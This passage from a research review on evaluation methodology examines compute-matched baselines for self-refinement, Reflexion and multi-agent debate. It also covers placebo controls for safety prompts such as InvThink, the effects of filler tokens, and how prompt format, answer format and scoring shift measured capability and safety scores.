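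| Plan first, then solve (1) | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Reflexion (1–10) | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Reflexion, forced to retry (7) | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Self-Refine (7) | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Best of eight, chosen by the model (9) | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate between three agents (9) | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

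No method was reliably better than the vote, and the ten results marked with an asterisk were reliably worse. Only best of eight with the 3B model and forced Reflexion with the 7B model, both on MATH-500, remained reliably worse after the stricter correction across all 36 comparisons.

Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and best of eight all have the model inspect its own output, and they did worse than the vote in all 18 comparisons. Mirzaei chose this grouping after seeing the results, so it doesn't test a prediction. The grouping he fixed in advance, which has debate instead of best of eight, also did worse than the vote in all 16 of its comparisons.

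Debate shows most clearly how the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. It beat a single step-by-step answer by 2.0 to 3.4 points in all four settings, so that comparison alone could suggest a consistent gain. But it lost by 2.3 to 5.6 points to a vote that used the same amount of compute, though none of the four losses is statistically significant on its own.

Self-Refine often did no better than a single answer. With the 1.5B model on GSM8K, both scored 72.0%, but Self-Refine used 1,784 tokens per question and the single answer used 292, a compute-equivalent tax of about 510%.

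With 150 questions, the study could reliably detect only differences of about five or six points or larger, so some of these methods may have a small benefit or do more harm than the table suggests. The randomised methods and the baseline each ran only once, and the intervals leave out the variation between runs. Mirzaei also used only one wording for each method.

### Choosing between the same eight answers

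Mirzaei's best evidence comes from comparing two selection rules on the same samples. In the best-of-eight method, the model chose one of eight solutions. For comparison, he took the most common answer among the same eight.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Most common answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 |
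| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 |

The penalty is significant for the two smaller models but not for the 7B model. As model size increases, the penalty shrinks steadily on GSM8K, but on MATH-500 it grows and then nearly disappears.

The 7B model did better mainly because it disagreed with the majority less often. On GSM8K, the 1.5B model overruled the majority on 30 of the 150 questions and the 7B model on eight. When either the 7B model's choice or the majority's was right, but not both, the model's was right 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. That figure must pass 50% for the model's choice to beat the vote. Mirzaei saw no trend towards this, but there were too few disagreements to rule one out.

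One of Mirzaei's checks reversed a result. Some MATH-500 answers hit the limit of 1,024 tokens per call and were counted as wrong. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 questions that every method had finished, best of eight with the 7B model went from 2.4 points below the equal-cost vote to 2.7 points above it. This filter removes the longer and harder questions, so the new result isn't clearly more trustworthy than the original.

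### A method that never ran

Reflexion had the best result in the table for the 1.5B model on GSM8K, 3.9 points above the vote. But the model marked its first answer correct on every question in both benchmarks, so the reflection and retry steps never ran. Mirzaei therefore measured one step-by-step answer followed by a short verdict.

The same code behaved differently on the 3B model, which retried on 23% of the GSM8K questions and 69% of the MATH-500 questions. Mirzaei therefore added the forced version, which always retries three times. It scored below the vote in every setting. The forced version isn't Reflexion as originally described, but it tests whether reflecting and retrying helps.

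A self-critique step that rewrites an answer only when it finds something harmful may never rewrite one on a maths benchmark. The benchmark would then show almost no alignment tax, even if rewriting makes answers worse. Evaluations of safety methods that decide when to act should report how often the method acted on the capability questions as well as on the harmful ones.

### Why debate might not help

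*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for debate's weak results. It represents an agent's belief as a weight on each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight, so it is right with probability p = a ÷ A, where a is the right answer's weight and A is the total.

In each round, the agent reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If c of the n answers are right, the agent's new probability of being right is

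p′ = (a + c) ÷ (A + n).

Now suppose that the agents it reads are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. The expected number of right answers is then np. Since a = pA, the expected new probability is

E[p′] = (pA + np) ÷ (A + n) = p.

For example, an agent with 6 of its 10 units of weight on the right answer is right 60% of the time. If it reads five answers and three are right, its new probability of being right is 9 ÷ 15, still 60%. A single debate can drift towards the right answer or away from it, but the average agent gets no more accurate, so the probability is what mathematicians call a martingale. A vote before the debate already captures the benefit of having several answers.

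The proof depends on the assumption that agents update by counting answers and ignoring the arguments for them. People who expect debate to work usually think correct arguments are more persuasive than incorrect ones, but the proof assumes they aren't. Experiments are needed to test whether real models update this way.

In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a simple vote over the debaters' first answers was more accurate on average than debate. Across seven benchmarks, a single Qwen2.5-7B agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The average accuracy of the five agents stayed roughly flat from one round of debate to the next. The vote used only answers that the debate had already generated, so it necessarily took less compute. Debate beat the vote on some benchmarks, including CommonSenseQA with the Qwen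 model, where it scored 85.7% and the vote 83.0%.

With a 32B model, voting and the best debate scored within half a point of each other on two benchmarks. On one of them, GSM8K, debate beat the single agent by 18 points, but that baseline was probably faulty, because it scored only 75.7%, below the 7B model's 87.1%.

Choi and colleagues also tried to make debate favour correct answers. When they used the answer key to stop agents from abandoning a right answer, debate beat voting by a wide margin. Practical versions, which steer agents towards the majority's answer, improved on ordinary debate, but the best averaged about 76%, slightly below voting alone.

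Debate can also make wrong answers look more certain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debate for three rounds on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Debate scored 1.5 points lower than voting with the same number of tokens, give or take about five points. All five agents agreed on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples. Anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled more often after a debate.

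Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined nine published studies of debate and other multi-agent systems. In 123 comparisons that included a repeated-sampling baseline, the multi-agent system had beaten a single answer. In 53 of these, it did not beat the repeated-sampling baseline. Most of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the proportion may not be typical of the field.

### Debate with larger models

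*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, by Tran and Kiela, tested larger models on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent had the whole thinking budget to itself, while in debate two agents split the same budget between their answers and critiques. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent scored 41.8% and debate 38.8%, averaged over four models and two benchmarks. At 10,000 tokens, the gap was 0.6 points. Debate was ahead at 100 tokens, but that budget is too small for useful reasoning in either system.

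Their theoretical argument is that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the context they come from, so a single agent with the whole context has at least as much to work with. This holds only for an ideal reader. A real model can miss something in its context that a discussion would bring out, so the argument doesn't show which system does better with equal tokens.

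Debate did better with the strongest of the four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MuSiQue, the harder benchmark, the model scored 3 to 5 points higher with debate than as a single agent at every budget from 500 to 10,000 tokens. Prompting the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering narrowed the gap, and closed it at 2,000 tokens. The single agent also tended to stop well short of the token limit, so debate may have scored higher because it used more tokens. The comparison also didn't include majority voting with equal compute. This is still the best evidence here that debate could help a capable model.

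*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) shows why a single agent with a higher output limit can be too weak a baseline. It gave one agent ten times the usual output limit and told it to try several approaches. On hard general-knowledge questions, a single Qwen agent scored 66.7% with 619 tokens, while debate scored 60.7% with 17,401. But on hard arithmetic problems, the same model scored 43.5% as a single agent with the larger limit and 58.8% with debate. The single agent stopped long before reaching its limit, so the arithmetic result doesn't show how well it could have scored using as many tokens as debate.

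### Self-refinement with larger models

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest test of self-refinement on larger models. It compares independent solutions with a chain in which the model sees its earlier work and tries to improve it. Independent solutions did better on competition maths and programming, for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller open models. In the maths tests, just telling the model to answer again worked better than asking it to find and fix problems.

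Gu and colleagues matched the number of solutions, not tokens, which probably favoured solutions written independently. Models given an earlier solution reasoned much less before writing the next, and sometimes copied it word for word. The researchers ruled out long inputs as the main cause, because adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code didn't lower accuracy. They concluded that seeing a previous solution makes the model less likely to explore others.

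These models are all well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and newer models may judge their own work better. But that improvement would have to be large enough to beat additional independent attempts, which also get better as models improve.

### What could reverse the result

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) reports that refinement can beat voting by a wide margin. The method generates eight solutions, puts each through four rounds of continuing, criticising and correcting, and then takes a vote. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500, it scored 58.0%, compared with 29.4% for a vote over eight samples. But the method makes 8 + 8 × 4 × 3 = 104 model calls, 13 times as many as the vote.

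The critiques contributed little, since the method still scored 55.6% without them. The baseline may also have been weak, because Mirzaei's instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 58.0% on his MATH-500 questions with an ordinary vote over eight samples. The other models that Bilal and colleagues tested gained less, beating the vote by 2.6 to 6.6 points on this benchmark.

A critic with better judgement than the model it criticises is a more promising source of gains. Mirzaei cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to check its own answers, beat majority voting. His own models of that size, which had no such training, only matched it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* reports that separately trained critics improve reasoning, and that critique fails when the critic has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the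 answer.

Models may also be better at correcting themselves while they reason than when asked to review a finished answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and found that the models often corrected them before finishing. This doesn't show that a separate round of critique improves answers enough to justify the extra tokens.

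External feedback gives the model information it didn't have. Huang and colleagues point to programming, where running the code can show that a solution is wrong and why. But when Gu and colleagues also used tests to choose among independent attempts, this still worked better than a chain of revisions in which the model saw its error messages.

Debate could also help if the agents know different things. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) proves that voting does at least as well as debate in its theoretical model at an equal budget, because voters can use for reasoning the tokens that debaters use to read each other's answers. The proof doesn't rule out debate doing better if reading the other answers raises the best accuracy the language model can reach. That seems more likely when each agent has different evidence or comes from a different developer than when they are copies with the same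 prompt.

On tasks without a checkable answer, there may be no majority answer to count. Self-Refine is meant largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve a response in many small ways. Huang and colleagues note that models can judge whether a response is inappropriate even when they can't find errors in their reasoning. Self-critique could therefore make responses safer even if it is a poor way to improve maths scores. It would then have a positive alignment tax, which a developer might accept.

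Debate as a safety method has a different aim from the debates in these experiments. Two capable models argue for opposing answers to help a weaker judge, human or machine, decide which is right. The method is measured by the judge's accuracy, and the debaters themselves may not become more accurate. The natural baselines are the same judge working alone for as long, and the same judge reading advice from a single model that uses as many tokens as both debaters combined. A debate that does worse than voting on GSM8K could still beat both baselines.

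## Separating what added text says from how much of it there is

Matching token budgets stops a safety method from winning just because it used more compute, but it doesn't explain why the method wins when the budgets are equal. A safety prompt might help because it makes the model think about harm, or because any instruction to stop and consider something would help. To tell these apart, researchers can compare the safety text with a placebo text that has the same length, position and form but no safety content. If the model gains as much from the placebo, the safety content isn't responsible for the gain.

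"Let's think about grammar first" might be a placebo for the opening "Let's think about safety first". Jeung and colleagues compared three openings, but all were about safety, so none could serve as a placebo.

### A design with five arms

In the hypothetical example, the prompt about harms raised the score from 60 to 63 and lengthened the reasoning from 500 to 800 tokens per problem. To find out why the score rose, the researcher could run the same problems under five conditions: nothing added, the safety text, neutral text of equal length, a generic instruction to reason carefully, and the safety text with budget forcing to hold the reasoning to 500 tokens. The prompt layout and scoring have to stay the same across all five.

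The table gives the scores the researcher would see if only one factor affected them. It assumes that the safety text and the generic instruction both lengthen the working from 500 tokens to 800 when nothing limits it, and that the neutral text leaves it at 500. It also assumes that the researcher pads the generic instruction to the length of the safety text.

| Arm | If only longer reasoning helps | If any added text helps | If only the safety content helps |
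|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety text | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Neutral text | 60 | 63 | 60 |
| Generic instruction to reason | 63 | 63 | 60 |
| Safety text, reasoning held to 500 tokens | 60 | 63 | 63 |

The safety text beats the plain prompt by three points in every column, so that comparison can't distinguish the explanations. Comparing it with the placebo isn't enough either, since its three-point lead over the neutral text in the first column comes only from getting the model to write more. The cleanest test of content compares the neutral text with the safety text held to 500 tokens, because the prompts and the traces are then equally long. The difference is three points in the last column and zero in the others.

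Five arms give ten possible comparisons:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Safety − nothing | The total effect |
| Neutral − nothing | The effect of extra text in the prompt, regardless of content |
| Generic − nothing | What an ordinary request to reason achieves |
| Fixed-length safety − nothing | The fixed-budget effect at 500 tokens |
| Safety − neutral | The effect of the content, including any longer reasoning it prompts |
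| Safety − generic | Whether it matters that the reasoning is about harm, if both traces are equally long |
| Generic − neutral | The effect of asking for reasoning, apart from the length of the request |
| Safety − fixed-length safety | What longer reasoning adds when the safety text is present |
| Fixed-length safety − neutral | The effect of the content at equal prompt and trace lengths |
| Fixed-length safety − generic | Little on its own, because content and trace length both differ |

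The researcher should choose the main comparison in advance, since each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. If budget forcing changes how the model finishes its answers, every arm in the comparison needs it. A safety text that makes long reasoning more productive might show no benefit at 500 tokens, so repeating the test with every arm at 800 tokens is worthwhile.

### Filler and pause tokens

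The second column of the first table may seem far-fetched, because neutral text shouldn't help solve a maths problem. Researchers have tested an extreme version with filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The model has to answer without writing any working.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) summarises the early results with filler tokens, which were mostly negative. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced models' reasoning with dots and found no benefit. Goyal and colleagues introduced a pause token, which improved scores on several benchmarks when included throughout pre-training but gave mixed results when included only in fine-tuning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau and colleagues (2024) found that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler on common maths and question-answering tests. Small models could learn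 to use filler, but they needed training on reasoning that splits into parallel parts.

Meaningless tokens can add computation because a language model does a fixed amount of processing at every token, whatever the token is. If dots follow a question, the model can work on part of the question at each dot and use all the results when it produces the answer. Processing at one token can't draw on later tokens, so filler at the start of the prompt wouldn't help in this way, according to an explanation on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Brauer and colleagues placed filler before the question and found no gain.

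Filler is a poor substitute for written reasoning. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back and build on it. Filler dots stay the same whatever the model has worked out, so they allow more parallel computation but not a longer chain of steps. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that filler can nevertheless extend what a model can compute.

Newer models often benefit from filler text. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 fairly easy competition maths problems. Its accuracy rose from 45% to 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Repeated dots gave 50%, and 300 words of the dummy text "lorem ipsum" gave 51%. With up to 12,000 tokens of ordinary reasoning, the same model solved 90.6% of the problems, so the gain from filler was only a small part of the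 gain from reasoning.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The table gives accuracy without and with filler for seven of them.

| Model | Multi-step arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
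| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

For the models with an asterisk, the researchers couldn't insert the filler into the model's response themselves, and this may have affected which responses they could count. The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is therefore less reliable than the gains of 10 to 11 points for Opus 4.5.

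The benefit of filler depends heavily on the task. Greenblatt found no significant gain for DeepSeek V3 on arithmetic, but Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. They also found good evidence that the model used the filler to work on the question. They could read intermediate values, such as the two numbers it needed to add, from its internal activity at the filler positions. When they took that activity from one question and inserted it while the model answered another, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate answers, and the model gave it outright 13% of the time.

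Extra computation may not explain every gain from filler. In one case, multiplication without worked examples in the prompt, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler still helped Qwen3-235B after they blocked the filler positions from using any earlier text, including the question. The model couldn't have used those positions to work on the question. Adding tokens also changes the answer's position and the model's attention pattern, so the researchers don't credit the gains to extra computation alone.

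A list of harms that the model writes after reading the question can provide this kind of working space, but a system prompt about safety can't, because it normally comes before the question. The placebo should therefore go in the same place as the safety text, and if the model writes the safety text itself, it should also write the placebo.

### Choosing neutral text

Neutral text used as a control can lower a model's score, which makes the safety text look better than it is. In Greenblatt's tests, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's arithmetic score from 53.2% to 31.8%, while stating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. If a safety text had no effect on this model, a researcher who compared it only with counting would report a gain of about 21 points. Comparing it with no added text as well would show that the gain came from the control's lower score.

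*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that filler raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by up to 12.4 points. But adding more than 64 padding tokens, which software normally uses to fill empty space, badly degraded three of the four models. Most models rarely have to process padding tokens as part of a question, so these tokens may be a less neutral placebo than they seem.

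Ordinary words can lower accuracy just as much. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on multiplication in one of Baherwani and colleagues' setups. Adding lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced its score to almost zero in cases where the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote long outputs. Researchers should check how many answers in each arm follow the required format before they interpret a difference in accuracy.

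Whether a text is neutral can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's multiplication score when the prompt had no worked examples, but raised it when the prompt had ten. Across 17 kinds of filler, those that lowered the score most without examples tended to raise it most with them. The order of the filler matters too. Brauer and colleagues found that scrambled numbers or letters helped DeepSeek V3 about ten points less than ordered ones on a simple addition task.

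Meaningful sentences resemble a safety prompt more closely, but their content can also affect accuracy. Irrelevant statistics lowered accuracy in the fruit-counting task described earlier, and a paragraph about gardening might distract a model in the same way. An instruction to check the grammar could make the model more careful in general, which would hide a real benefit of the safety text. No placebo avoids both problems for every model, so a researcher should choose several before seeing any results and report each one separately. If the safety text beats a list of numbers but not a request to check the grammar, its benefit probably comes from asking for a check of some kind.

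### InvThink

*INVTHINK* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety method much like the invented prompt about harms. The model lists ways its response could go wrong, explains the consequences, decides how to avoid them, and then answers. Developers can use the method as a prompt or train a model to follow it. For the training version, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote traces of this kind for about 30,000 examples, and a smaller model learned to imitate them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded safe responses.

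The first version of the paper claims that InvThink preserves reasoning ability and often improves general capabilities. The evidence comes from Qwen3-8B on four reasoning benchmarks:

| Version of Qwen3-8B | GPQA | MATH500 | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46% | 50% | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 40% | 45% | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| InvThink fine-tuning | 47% | 52% | 72% | 74% | 61% |
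| InvThink fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 51% | 55% | 74% | 73% | 63% |

The fully trained model gained five points on GPQA and MATH500 but lost two on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Kim and colleagues suggest that listing possible failures teaches the model to examine a problem's constraints and edge cases more thoroughly.

The table doesn't include token counts, so the model may simply have written more. The scores also come from a single seed. If the test used all 500 MATH500 problems and the two models differed on a fifth of them, the margin of error would be about 3.9 points, as in the earlier worked example. That figure doesn't account for variation between training runs.

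The comparison with ordinary safety fine-tuning rules out the explanation that any training on these safety prompts would have raised the scores. But that baseline was trained on prompts and responses without reasoning traces, so InvThink's lead over it could come from learning to reason before answering, from imitating a stronger model, or from the focus on harm. A baseline trained on Gemini's ordinary reasoning about the same prompts, with traces of equal length, would separate the effect of the focus on harm from the other two.

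In the latest version of the paper, from 2026, Kim and colleagues ran a comparison close to this one. They trained models on either forward or inverse reasoning with matched token counts and found no clear difference in safety. This suggests that much of the safety benefit from training may come from reasoning in general, though a null result can also mean that the test was too small to detect a difference. They didn't run the comparison on the reasoning benchmarks, so it can't explain the gains on GPQA and MATH500.

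The reasoning scores are the same in both versions, but the latest version makes more cautious claims elsewhere. The first version attributed some differences between model families to their architecture, while the latest says the experiments can't identify the cause. The latest version also adds an experiment with a second teacher model, which again produced safer students, but this experiment also measured only safety. The paper calls for testing more teachers before concluding that the choice of teacher doesn't matter.

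There is better evidence that the content of the prompt matters for safety. TRIDENT tests models with harmful requests in law, finance and medicine and scores the responses from 1 (safest) to 5. In the first version, Qwen3-8B scored 2.79 with an ordinary request to reason, 2.30 with a safety instruction and 2.00 with the InvThink prompt. A generic instruction to reason therefore doesn't account for the improvement. Kim and colleagues didn't report results for these prompts on maths or science.

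Extra tokens could still explain part of the safety gain. A chart in both versions shows that methods using more tokens tended to be safer, with InvThink the safest and roughly on the trend line. Kim and colleagues interpret this as more effective use of tokens, but InvThink would also lie on the line if token count alone determined safety. InvThink would have to lie clearly above the line to show that it used its tokens better.

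The low MATH500 scores are another reason for caution. The paper reports only 18% for gpt-oss-20b and 36% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is below the 50% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Jeung and colleagues measured 90.4% for an 8-billion-parameter model on the same benchmark. Something in the test probably held the scores down, perhaps a tight token limit or a failure to recognise correct answers. If so, InvThink may have gained five points by finishing more answers or presenting them differently.

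Even if the gain is real, it may not come from thinking about harm. InvThink prompts the model for ways its output could be "unsafe, incorrect, unethical, or harmful". In the paper's example from MATH500, the model works out how many boys are at a maths club meeting by testing each possible number of girls and ruling out the one that doesn't fit. This is ordinary error checking. A useful sixth arm would prompt the model only for ways its answer could be incorrect, with the same headings and about as many words. If it scored as well as InvThink on maths, a developer could get the capability gain without the safety content.

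### A dissociation test

Researchers can sometimes learn about the role of compute without a placebo by comparing two parts of a task that respond differently to extra reasoning. If the part that uses more tokens improves less, token count can't be the only thing that matters.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that makes this possible. The game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. In the sampling phase, the player chooses a button in each of 2 to 15 rounds. Up to three of the four buttons may be unavailable in any round. In the inference phase, the player names the button that favours red.

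The best possible player wins about 68% of games. To score sampling, the researchers calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have won with the evidence a model collected, and subtracted that from 68%. To score inference, they subtracted the model's win rate from the perfect reasoner's. Suppose a model wins 50% of its games and a perfect reasoner with the same evidence would have won 60%. The model has lost 8 percentage points through poor sampling and 10 through poor inference.

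Eight models played with low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced the loss from inference by 10.9 points on average, but the loss from sampling by 3.0. Yet sampling used more tokens in gpt-oss-20b, the one model whose tokens the researchers counted by phase. At high effort, each sampling round used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens, and the final decision used about 2,000 to 5,000. Guiomar and colleagues conclude that token count alone doesn't readily explain why high effort reduced the loss from inference more.

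Sampling had less room to improve than inference, but that doesn't fully explain why high effort helped it less. The paper's results for individual models show that, at low effort, the models lost an average of about 8 points through sampling and 14 through inference. High effort removed less than two-fifths of the sampling loss and more than three-quarters of the inference loss.

The contrast is much smaller for gpt-oss-20b itself, whose sampling loss fell by about 6 points and inference loss by about 7. The phase with more tokens still didn't improve more, but the large contrast comes from averaging in seven other models whose tokens nobody counted by phase. Those models may have divided their reasoning differently.

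The result rules out the explanation that every extra token adds the same number of points, but compute could still explain it if tokens help more on some tasks than on others, as they did on FrontierMath and HealthBench in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Combining the evidence at the end may benefit more from a few thousand tokens than choosing the next button does from ten thousand.

A researcher could apply the same idea to a safety prompt by testing it on questions where thinking about harm should help, such as which medicines are dangerous together, and on algebra, where it shouldn't. If the prompt produces a larger gain on the medical questions without adding more tokens there than on the algebra, that is some evidence that its content helps. But medical questions may benefit more from any kind of reasoning, so the researcher should also run the generic instruction on both sets.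 The gain attributable to the safety content is then the safety prompt's advantage over the generic instruction on the medical questions minus its advantage on the algebra.

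## Changes in prompt format, answer format and scoring

A safety method can raise a score by changing the test format without changing the model's knowledge, even when both arms use the same number of tokens and a placebo has ruled out the effect of extra text. These format confounds include changing the layout or wording of the prompt, replacing multiple choice with open answers, requiring a particular output structure, and affecting how the scoring program reads the answer.

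Even meaningless characters at the end of a prompt can change a model's score. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) added different endings, such as a space and a line break, to the HumanEval programming problems. The same 7-billion-parameter model solved between 0% and 34% of them, depending on the ending.

Answer options let a model recognise an answer it might not have produced unaided. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 50 questions from MMLU, a test covering many subjects. The models answered 85.4% correctly with the options and 76.2% without them.

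The required answer format can affect accuracy even after the model has finished reasoning. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B had to join the last letters of several words. From the same reasoning traces, it answered correctly 86.8% of the time in plain text and 91.6% of the time when software enforced JSON, a notation that puts data into labelled fields, and blocked invalid answers.

Scoring rules can have the largest effect. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that one model scored 0.3% when its answers had to match the answer key exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

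### Prompt layout and wording

Much of the concern about prompt layout goes back to *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), which varied capitalization, spacing, punctuation and option numbering while keeping each prompt's meaning the same. On 53 tasks, with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points under one format, the trailing model led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time.

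Those models are old, and the scoring method may have exaggerated the problem. Sclar and colleagues mostly compared the probabilities a model gave to the listed options, rather than scoring its written answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. With probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on the school science questions in ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model checked Gemma-2's written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point. On maths problems, an ordinary scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions gave scores about as stable as the language-model judge's.

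The wording still affected individual answers, though these changes largely cancelled out in the averages. People graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 versions. For 27% of the questions, at least one version changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the figure was 48%.

With the language-model judge, the remaining standard deviation between versions on ARC-Challenge was about 0.5 to 2 points, depending on the model. If a researcher picks one version at random for each arm, the difference between the arms has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 0.7 to 2.8 points. Variation of this size could produce a three-point gain by chance but is very unlikely to produce a ten-point one.

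The newest models in Hua and colleagues' study came out in early 2025. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) argues that later models depend less on carefully chosen examples but remain sensitive to wording, the requested output format and the available tools. It doesn't measure the size of these effects in the newest models.

### Multiple choice and open answers

Gringras's main experiment tested whether a model's safety scores change when it runs inside a scaffold, software that splits up tasks or calls the model repeatedly. Gringras registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, and reports several later changes to the plan. The study tested six models as they stood in February 2026: DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The four benchmarks covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy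 (agreeing with a user's stated opinions) and whether models refuse the right requests. Gringras analysed 60,112 scored responses.

With direct prompting, 75.9% of responses counted as safe. One scaffold let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, and another added a critic that checked the answer for safety and accuracy. Each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, within the two-point margin that Gringras set in advance for treating conditions as equivalent.

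A third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. In this scaffold, the model split each question into sub-questions, answered them in separate calls, and combined the results. The splitting step usually dropped the answer options, so the model answered most sub-questions without them. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the original prompts contained markers of answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question prompts did. The final call did include the whole question again.

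To test whether the missing options caused the loss, Gringras added them back to every sub-question prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. The table gives the number of safe answers out of 200.

| Model | Direct prompting | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
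| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, restoring the options recovered about 60% of the loss. The new prompts also told the model to consider the options, which may explain part of the recovery. The rest of the loss may come from splitting up the question or from the scaffold's other instructions.

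A smaller experiment compared the two answer formats directly, using 220 matched questions and five models. Gringras fixed its design before collecting data but did not preregister it.

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (share of non-sycophantic answers) | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
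| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Changing the format shifted measured safety by about 5 to 20 points and could change which model looked safest. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored best in multiple choice (57.1%, compared with 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 led with open answers (75.0%, compared with 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

These differences measure the combined effect of changing the answer format and the scoring. A program extracted the chosen letter from multiple-choice responses, while a language model judged the open ones. A lenient judge could make open answers look safer even if the tested model behaved no differently. Gringras had a language model check 30 of the judged BBQ answers, and it found no lenient verdicts, but no person regraded the open answers blind.

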